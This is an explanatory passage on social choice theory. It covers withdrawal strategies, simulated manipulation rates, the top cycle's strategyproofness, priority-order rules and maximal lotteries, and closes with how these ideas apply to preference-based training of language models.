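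Voters could also try to trick a candidate into withdrawing. Suppose 32 of A's 45 supporters vote A, C, B and the other 13 vote B, A, C. The three candidates still form a cycle, but now A has the fewest first choices, with 32 against 33 for B and 35 for C. Counting these ballots again by IRV would eliminate A and elect C. If B prefers A to C, B might withdraw, and A would then beat C 55–45. Green-Armytage calls this the "cooperative victim strategy" and thinks it would rarely work, because B can refuse. B also has a good reason to, since a second vote comes before any elimination and B would win it if everyone voted sincerely.

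### Simulated elections

Green-Armytage tested the procedure on simulated elections with three candidates, running 100,000 trials for each setting. Voters and candidates had random positions, as in the earlier simulations. The table shows the share of elections with 999 voters in which no group could get a result it preferred by voting insincerely:

| Rule | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
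|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgson–Hare, if the withdrawal trick never works | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| IRV among the finalists | 81.5% | 93.6% | 97.2% |
| Minimax | 84.0% | 80.4% | 79.7% |
| Plurality | 70.8% | 76.5% | 78.6% |
| Dodgson–Hare, if the trick works whenever possible | 70.0% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Borda | 48.3% | 53.1% | 55.4% |

Dodgson–Hare ranks first if candidates never fall for the trick, but does worse than plurality if they always do. Its actual performance would probably be closer to the first result, because a serious candidate would have advisers and access to the published counts. The improvement over IRV among the finalists is largest with one dimension, the case most like a partisan election.

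These results support letting candidates withdraw more than they support holding a second vote. Green-Armytage assumed that candidates withdraw whenever doing so would elect someone closer to them, but did not model how voters would respond to a suspicious cycle, so a version with only one round of voting would have the same scores. Real finalists might refuse to withdraw because they hoped to win the second vote, or because their party would not let them.

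### The costs of a second vote

Since real elections almost always have a Condorcet winner, a city would rarely need to vote again. But officials would still have to keep a date free, and they would not know until the end of the first count whether they needed it or how many candidates would be on the ballot. Second votes could become more common if voters tried burying.

Lower turnout in the second vote could change the majorities even if nobody changed their mind. In the 100-voter example, 55 voters prefer B to A. If 11 of them stayed home and all of A's supporters voted again, A would beat B 45–44. Those who stayed home might well be C's supporters, because C has little chance of winning. The voters who created the false cycle would then benefit from the second vote.

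Repeated voting does not always lead to the sincere Condorcet winner either. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) describes an election in which all voters revise their ballots at once in response to each result. The winner alternates between the sincere Condorcet winner and another candidate, so the result depends on when the voting stops. Dodgson's procedure would stop at the first Condorcet winner, but the example shows why a limit on the number of rounds is useful.

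The developers of the programming language Python adopted a rule without such a limit in 2018, when they had to choose a new form of governance after their leader stepped down. *PEP 8001* (Cannon, Heimes and colleagues, 2018) set out a ranked vote on seven proposals and an eighth option, "Further discussion", which resembles Dodgson's "no election". If there was a tie or a cycle, the developers would hold a new one-week election among the options involved and repeat it until one of them won. One proposal won outright, so they did not need another election. Brett Cannon writes in *An update on Python's governance* that it would have won under any version of the Condorcet method.

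A small group can easily add a week of online voting, and members who know one another can discuss why a cycle arose. A city would have to reopen its polling stations and persuade people to return, so it should allow at most one extra vote and use IRV among the finalists if the cycle persists. Letting candidates withdraw costs less than a new election and does well in the simulations, but it is harder to defend when the cycle reflects voters' sincere preferences, because one losing candidate could then choose the winner.

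## Leaving the last choice to a chairperson, a fixed order or a lottery

The last choice can also be made without consulting the voters again. A chairperson can pick one of the finalists, a committee can rank the options in advance and take the highest-ranked finalist, or officials can draw lots. Brandt and Lederer point out that American politics already uses such methods. Some states settle tied elections by lot, the vice president breaks ties in the Senate, and the House of Representatives chooses the president from the three leading candidates if nobody wins a majority. Voters lose control over the last step but have less reason to misreport their preferences.

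### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by casting an insincere ballot. Suppose a rule always elects exactly one of three or more candidates, and each candidate wins under some set of ballots. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that such a rule is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Every method of counting the ballots a second time can therefore be manipulated in some elections, though how often varies by method.

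Critics of the theorem have mostly objected to the requirement of exactly one winner. If half of the voters prefer A and the other half prefer B, no rule that treats voters and candidates equally can choose between them. A rule that may select several candidates avoids this problem, but it needs a new definition of strategyproofness, because voters rank individual candidates and the definition has to compare sets of them.

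### Comparing two lists of finalists

Brandt and Lederer use a comparison that the literature attributes to Peter Fishburn. A voter prefers a new list of finalists to an old one if two conditions hold:

- The voter prefers every added candidate to everyone on the old list.
- The voter prefers everyone on the new list to every removed candidate.

Take one of B's five supporters in the 15-voter election, who rank the candidates B, C, A, D:

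| Old list | New list | Is the new list better for this voter? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C | Yes, because it removes the worst of the three |
| A, C | A, B, C | Yes, because it adds someone better than both |
| A, B, C | C | Neither list is better |
| A, B | C | Neither list is better |

In the simplest case, a chairperson picks the finalist they like best, and the voters do not know the chairperson's preferences. If the list shrinks from A, B and C to B and C, a voter who prefers B to C and C to A gains if the chairperson would have picked A and loses nothing otherwise. If it shrinks to C alone, the same voter gains if the chairperson would have picked A but loses if the chairperson would have picked B. One list is better than another for a voter only if it gives at least as good a winner whatever the chairperson's ranking, and a better winner under at least one ranking. The same comparison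 works for a lottery in which each candidate has a fixed weight that the voters do not know.

Most common rules fail even this cautious test. In an example from Brandt and Lederer, two voters rank three candidates a, b, c, two rank them c, a, b, and one ranks them b, c, a. Under plurality rule, a and c tie with two first choices each. The fifth voter, who prefers c to a, can make c the sole winner by ranking c first. The same change of ballot also helps this voter under minimax and under the Borda count, where a wins if everyone is sincere but a and c tie after the change.

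The fifth voter does not gain from changing their ballot under the top cycle. When all ballots are sincere, the three candidates form a cycle and all are finalists. After the change, c is the only finalist, so the fifth voter avoids a but loses any chance of electing b, their favourite.

### Brandt and Lederer's theorem

In a theorem published in 2023, Brandt and Lederer proved that the top cycle is the only rule that meets four conditions. A rule here means any method of selecting one or more candidates from the ballots of an electorate of any size. For each condition there is a rule that fails it and meets the other three:

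| Condition | Rule that fails only this condition |
|---|---|
| The selection depends only on the margins | Select everyone whom at least one voter ranks first |
| The rule is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense | Select the candidates with the highest Borda score |
| Copying the whole electorate changes nothing | Find the top cycle, but treat a margin of one vote as a tie |
| Every possible list is the selection for some set of ballots | Select the Condorcet winner if there is one, and everyone otherwise |

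The first condition allows a rule to use the size of each majority, but not first-choice totals or other details of the ballots. The third concerns replacing each voter with, say, two identical voters, which doubles every margin. Suppose a rule treats a margin of one as a tie. If A beats B 2–1, the rule selects both candidates, but after doubling, A wins 4–2 and the rule selects only A.

The fourth condition ensures that a rule can be as selective as the ballots warrant. For any group of candidates, there are ballots on which the members all tie with one another and each beats every outsider. That group is then the smallest dominant set, so the top cycle meets the condition. Without ties, a top cycle can't have exactly two candidates, so the theorem requires electorates in which ties can occur.

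To see why the top cycle is strategyproof, let H be the list of finalists when everyone is honest and M the list after one or more voters misreport their preferences. Suppose every voter who misreports prefers M to H.

- If M only removes candidates from H, the voters honestly prefer everyone in M to everyone removed. Returning to their honest ballots therefore cannot weaken M against the removed candidates, so M beats them on the honest ballots too. M also beats everyone outside H, because its members belong to H. M is then a dominant set smaller than H, which contradicts the choice of H as the smallest.
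- If M adds somebody, the voters honestly prefer each added candidate to everyone in H. Their honest ballots already give H no support against the added candidates, so misreporting cannot reduce that support, and H still beats them. A member of H missing from M would then beat an added candidate, although everyone in M beats everyone outside it. So M contains all of H. H beats the rest of M and everyone outside M, which makes it a dominant set smaller than M, another contradiction.

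The argument covers groups as well as single voters, so a party cannot improve the list for all its supporters by coordinating their ballots.

The harder part is showing that no other rule works. Adding two voters with opposite rankings changes no margin, so a proof about rules that use only margins can always assume that some voter has the ranking needed for the next step. Brandt and Lederer use this to show first that reordering the unselected candidates must have no effect. They then show that the rule selects a single candidate exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, that it always selects at least the whole top cycle, and that the selected candidates always form a dominant set.

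They also establish that the rule is "robust", meaning that if the group it selects on one set of ballots is also dominant on another, it selects nobody outside that group there. The fourth condition then leaves only the top cycle. Suppose a robust rule selects a dominant set larger than the smallest one, S, in some election. The fourth condition requires the rule to select exactly S on some set of ballots. Since S is also dominant in the first election, robustness means the rule can select nobody outside S there, which contradicts the assumption that it selects a larger set.

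A strategyproof rule therefore cannot use the size of the majorities, even though the theorem's first condition allows it to. This is a strong argument for the top cycle as a first stage if Fishburn's comparison describes how voters think. A stricter definition of strategyproofness would require the honest result to be better than every other result a voter could obtain. Brandt and Lederer report that Ching and Zhou proved in 2002 that only dictatorships and rules that ignore the ballots meet this definition.

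### When voters can predict the final choice

The guarantee applies only when the final choice does not depend on the ballots. It does not apply when IRV, the Borda count or minimax is used to choose among the finalists, because a voter can then use the same ballot to influence both who the finalists are and which of them wins.

Voters must also be unable to predict the choice. If everyone knows the chairperson's ranking, the top cycle and the chairperson together form a rule that elects exactly one candidate, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. In the 15-voter election, whichever finalist the chairperson is known to favour, one of the three camps can gain by moving another candidate up:

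| Chairperson's known choice | Camp that can gain | Insincere ranking | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The five who rank B, C, A, D | C, B, A, D | C |
| B | The four who rank C, A, B, D | A, C, B, D | A |
| C | The six who rank D, A, B, C | D, B, A, C | B |

In each row, one camp's insincere ballots create a Condorcet winner whom that camp prefers to the candidate the chairperson would otherwise choose. The chairperson then has only one finalist to choose from.

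A lottery with equal chances is harder to exploit, but voters can still manipulate it. If B's five supporters vote sincerely, A, B and C each have an equal chance of winning. If they rank C first instead, C wins for certain. They gain from this if they consider C closer in value to B than to A. Fishburn's comparison does not count the change as an improvement, because it would leave them worse off under a lottery that heavily favoured B. The top cycle therefore protects best against manipulation when voters know little about how the final choice will turn out. That may be realistic with an outside arbitrator, but members of a small committee usually know what their chairperson wants.

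### The conflict with Pareto-optimality

The theorem also explains why the top cycle's main weakness is hard to repair. Brandt and Lederer dropped the condition that every list must be possible and considered rules that treat all candidates equally and can elect any of them alone. If such a rule uses only margins, is unaffected by copying the electorate and is strategyproof, it always selects a dominant set. In the earlier election where every voter prefers Z to W, the only dominant set is the whole field, so each of these rules selects every candidate, including W.

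In 2016, Brandt and Geist proved with the help of a computer that no rule based only on who wins each pairing is both strategyproof in Fishburn's sense and certain to exclude Pareto-dominated candidates. But if ties cannot occur, the uncovered set meets both requirements in elections with at most four candidates. With five or more, it is not strategyproof. Removing dominated candidates before finding the top cycle also meets both requirements, but this requires the full ballots.

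The top cycle does meet a weaker standard of efficiency, because voters never all prefer another list to it in Fishburn's sense. In the election with W, removing W and keeping X, Y and Z could hurt voter 1, who ranks W above X. If the chairperson preferred W to the other three and then X to Y and Z, X would win instead of W with the shorter list. The shorter list is better only for voters who rank W last, and only voter 3 does. Brandt and Lederer report that, among rules based only on who wins each pairing, none with longer lists meets this standard, and none with shorter lists is strategyproof while also treating candidates equally and being able to elect any of them alone.

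### A fixed priority order

A committee can avoid a chairperson's discretion or a lottery by adopting a priority order before the vote and electing the finalist who ranks highest in it. There is often a sensible order for policies. Horan and Sprumont (2022), in *Two-stage majoritarian choice*, suggest putting cheaper or more equitable policies first, and note that legislatures often prioritize proposals by the order in which members submitted them or by how far they depart from existing law. There is rarely a neutral order for candidates in a public election, and alphabetical order would give some people a permanent advantage.

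Under this method, extra support never makes a winner lose, because it adds no new finalists and the winner still has the highest priority. Extra support also never makes a winner lose under minimax among the finalists, but it can under IRV.

It can, however, make inconsistent choices from different groups. Take four candidates with these results:

- x beats c, c beats d and d beats x.
- x beats y, and y beats d.

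Let the priority order be y, x, c, d. The candidates x, c and d form a cycle, so if only they stand, all three are finalists and x wins on priority. If only x and y stand, x wins because x beats y. But if all four stand, y is a finalist whatever the result between y and c, because y beats d, who beats x, who beats c. Since y has the highest priority, y wins.

So x wins in each of the two smaller groups but loses when they combine. This violates expansion consistency, the requirement that a candidate chosen from each of two groups also be chosen from the two together. The top cycle itself meets a stronger version of this requirement, but choosing one of its members by priority can violate the requirement. Here, y loses to x head to head and becomes a finalist only because y beats d, yet y wins because it ranks above x in the priority order.

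### Horan and Sprumont's two-stage rule

Horan and Sprumont object to any rule that stops at a list. At best, they argue, it postpones the decision, and at worst it hands the decision to an arbitrary and possibly undemocratic procedure. They propose using a priority order in a different way:

1. Eliminate every candidate who loses to somebody with higher priority.
2. Elect the candidate who beats all the others who are left.

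The second step always produces a winner. Of any two candidates who survive the first step, the one with lower priority must beat the other, or the first step would have eliminated the lower one. So the lowest-priority survivor beats all the other survivors. The winner is the candidate lowest in the order who beats everyone above them.

With the order y, x, c, d, the first step eliminates c, who loses to x, and d, who loses to y. That leaves y and x, and x wins. The rule also elects x from {x, c, d} and from {x, y}, so the inconsistency disappears. In a cycle of three, the rule elects whichever of the two highest-priority candidates beats the other. In the 15-voter election, the order A, B, C, D elects A, while A, C, B, D elects C, even though A has the highest priority in both.

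Horan and Sprumont proved that, when there are no ties, the rules of this form are the only ones that always elect exactly one candidate and meet four conditions:

- **Expansion consistency**, as defined above.
- **Weak WARP**, a weaker form of the axiom used by Ehlers and Sprumont. Suppose a wins against b alone, and a also wins in a large group that includes b. Then b must not win in any intermediate group that includes both.
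- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** Only the results among the candidates who are standing may affect the choice.
- **Reversal improvement.** If every head-to-head result were reversed, the rule would elect somebody else, and the original winner beats that candidate in the original results.

Expansion consistency follows from the description of the winner. If x wins in two groups, x beats everyone in both who has higher priority than x. Everyone with lower priority than x loses to someone above them in their own group, and still does when the groups are combined, so x wins the combined group too.

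The fourth condition rules out electing the highest-priority finalist. Reversing a cycle of three produces another cycle of three, so that method would elect the same candidate before and after the reversal. Under the two-stage rule, the reversal changes which of the two highest-priority candidates beats the other, and the winner changes. It is debatable whether this is a serious advantage. It seems odd for a rule to elect the same candidate when every majority is reversed, but each candidate in the cycle has one win and one loss either way.

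The shortlist from the first step can differ from the top cycle. With the order D, A, B, C, it contains D and A in the 15-voter election, although D is the Condorcet loser. But the winner always belongs to the top cycle. Suppose a candidate w outside the top cycle won. Every member of the top cycle beats w, so they must all have lower priority than w, or the first step would have eliminated w. The highest-priority member of the top cycle survives the first step, because everyone above it is outside the top cycle and loses to it. But this member has lower priority than w and beats w, so w cannot be the winner.

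Every member of the top cycle can also win under some order. One such order is the ranking used for the amendment procedure, which puts that member first and places each candidate directly above one they beat. The first step then eliminates everyone except that member. Whoever sets the order therefore has the same power as under the amendment procedure, and could get the Pareto-dominated candidate W elected with the order W, X, Y, Z.

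For a given order, though, Horan and Sprumont's two-stage rule respects majorities more than simply electing the highest-priority finalist. If the two methods choose different candidates, a majority always prefers the two-stage winner. The two-stage winner beats every candidate with higher priority, and that includes the other method's choice because both are finalists. Under either method, extra support never turns a winner into a loser. A committee that already has a defensible order of priority therefore has good reason to prefer the two-stage rule. Neither method is strategyproof, because voters know the order in advance.

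### Maximal lotteries

A draw treats the finalists equally without requiring an order of priority. The simplest version gives each finalist the same chance, so A, B and C each have a one-third chance in the 15-voter election. A maximal lottery instead sets the chances from the margins. Germain Kreweras described the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984.

A lottery gives each candidate x a probability *p*(x), and the probabilities add up to one. It is maximal if, for every candidate y,

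sum over all x of *p*(x) × margin(x, y) ≥ 0

In other words, for any candidate proposed in place of the draw, at least as many voters on average prefer the drawn winner as prefer that candidate. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only lottery that meets this condition elects that candidate with certainty. In a cycle no single candidate can meet it, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games guarantees that some lottery does. The game is the one that defines the bipartisan set, except that the winning party gains the margin of victory instead of a single point. If the number of voters is odd and everyone ranks all the candidates, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

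In the 15-voter election, A beats B by 5, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 3. Suppose D has no chance. The lottery must then break even against each of the other three:

- Against A: 3*p*(C) − 5*p*(B) = 0
- Against B: 5*p*(A) − 7*p*(C) = 0
- Against C: 7*p*(B) − 3*p*(A) = 0

The solution gives A a 7/15 chance of being drawn, B 3/15 and C 5/15. The drawn winner always beats D by a margin of 3, so the condition holds for D with D's chance of being drawn set at zero. In any cycle of three, each finalist's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two. A benefits from B's large win over C, because C is the only candidate who beats A.

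No candidate outside the top cycle can have a positive chance in a maximal lottery. Suppose a lottery sometimes elects an outsider. Compare it with a second lottery that draws again whenever an outsider comes up, until it elects a finalist. When the first lottery elects a finalist, the two are evenly matched on average, because both then choose among the finalists with the same probabilities. When the first elects an outsider, the second elects someone who beats that outsider. The second lottery therefore does better overall, so the first was not maximal. (If the first lottery elects only outsiders, any finalist does better.)

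A maximal lottery may also give some finalists no chance of winning. In *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*, lorxus regards this as desirable, since a member of the top cycle can be much worse than the others. In the election where everyone prefers Z to W, the maximal lottery gives W no chance, unlike an even draw.

Maximal lotteries are also efficient in a stronger sense. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker compared ways of converting margins into payoffs in the game. They proved that only the version that uses the margins themselves always avoids lotteries that could be improved for some voters without making others worse off. In one of their examples, five voters rank nine candidates, and the pattern of wins is symmetrical. Any rule that ignores the margins and treats candidates equally, such as an even draw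 among the finalists, must then give each candidate a chance of 1/9. Yet all five voters would be better off if the chances of three of the candidates were transferred to three others.

The disadvantage is that the ballots now influence the final choice, so the guarantee against manipulation no longer applies. In the 15-voter election, suppose one of B's five supporters ranks C above B. B's margin over C falls from 7 to 5, and the chances change as follows:

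| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere ballots | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| One of B's supporters ranks C first | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| Three of them rank C first | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

By ranking B lower, B's supporters raise B's chance of winning and reduce that of A, whom they like less than B or C. Under an even draw, the same ballots would not change anyone's chance, because the three finalists would stay the same.

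Brandl and colleagues proved that when there is a Condorcet winner, no single voter can misreport their preferences in a way that makes the result more likely to be better than worse for them. They also proved that, under the version that uses the margins themselves, some voter can always gain in this way if every candidate loses to somebody and every possible ranking appears on at least one ballot.

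In Minneapolis in 2021, a maximal lottery would have given Worlobah a 71% chance of winning, Arab 23% and Gordon 6%, while an equal draw would have given each of them one third. Worlobah's chance is so high because Arab beat Gordon, the only candidate who beat Worlobah, by 226 votes.

An even draw is the better choice if the cycle has three members and manipulation is the main concern, since none of the three can be Pareto-dominated. A maximal lottery is safer when the top cycle is large and may contain very weak candidates, as when a small panel ranks many options. Public elections would rarely need either method, because they usually have a Condorcet winner, who is then the only finalist. If a draw were needed, officials would have to persuade the losing candidates' supporters to accept a result decided by chance.

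### The same test for language models

Developers train language models, the AI systems that write text, partly on people's judgments of which of two responses is better. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method "Smith consistent" if the fully trained model gives only responses in the top cycle of those judgments. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is not Smith consistent. It fits a score to each response and then trains the model to produce responses with high scores. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*). The method can therefore miss even a Condorcet winner. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot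 and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of five people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's first choice, but red leads the Borda count 7–6.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to give responses that people prefer to those of an opposing model. For a single prompt, its ideal solution is a maximal lottery, and Liu and colleagues proved that this solution is Smith consistent when no two responses tie. Shi and colleagues extended this to other payoffs that change continuously near an even split of opinion. Such a payoff ensures Smith consistency exactly when a response that only a minority prefers earns less than a tie, and the payoffs to the two sides always average to the payoff for a tie. Some models used to predict people's preferences do not guarantee the second condition, so training with them may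 not be Smith consistent. Developers also usually penalise the trained model for departing from its original behaviour, which can leave some probability on responses outside the top cycle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a weaker result for a method based on average win rates. With a suitable choice of which responses to compare, every response in the top cycle becomes more likely than any outside it.
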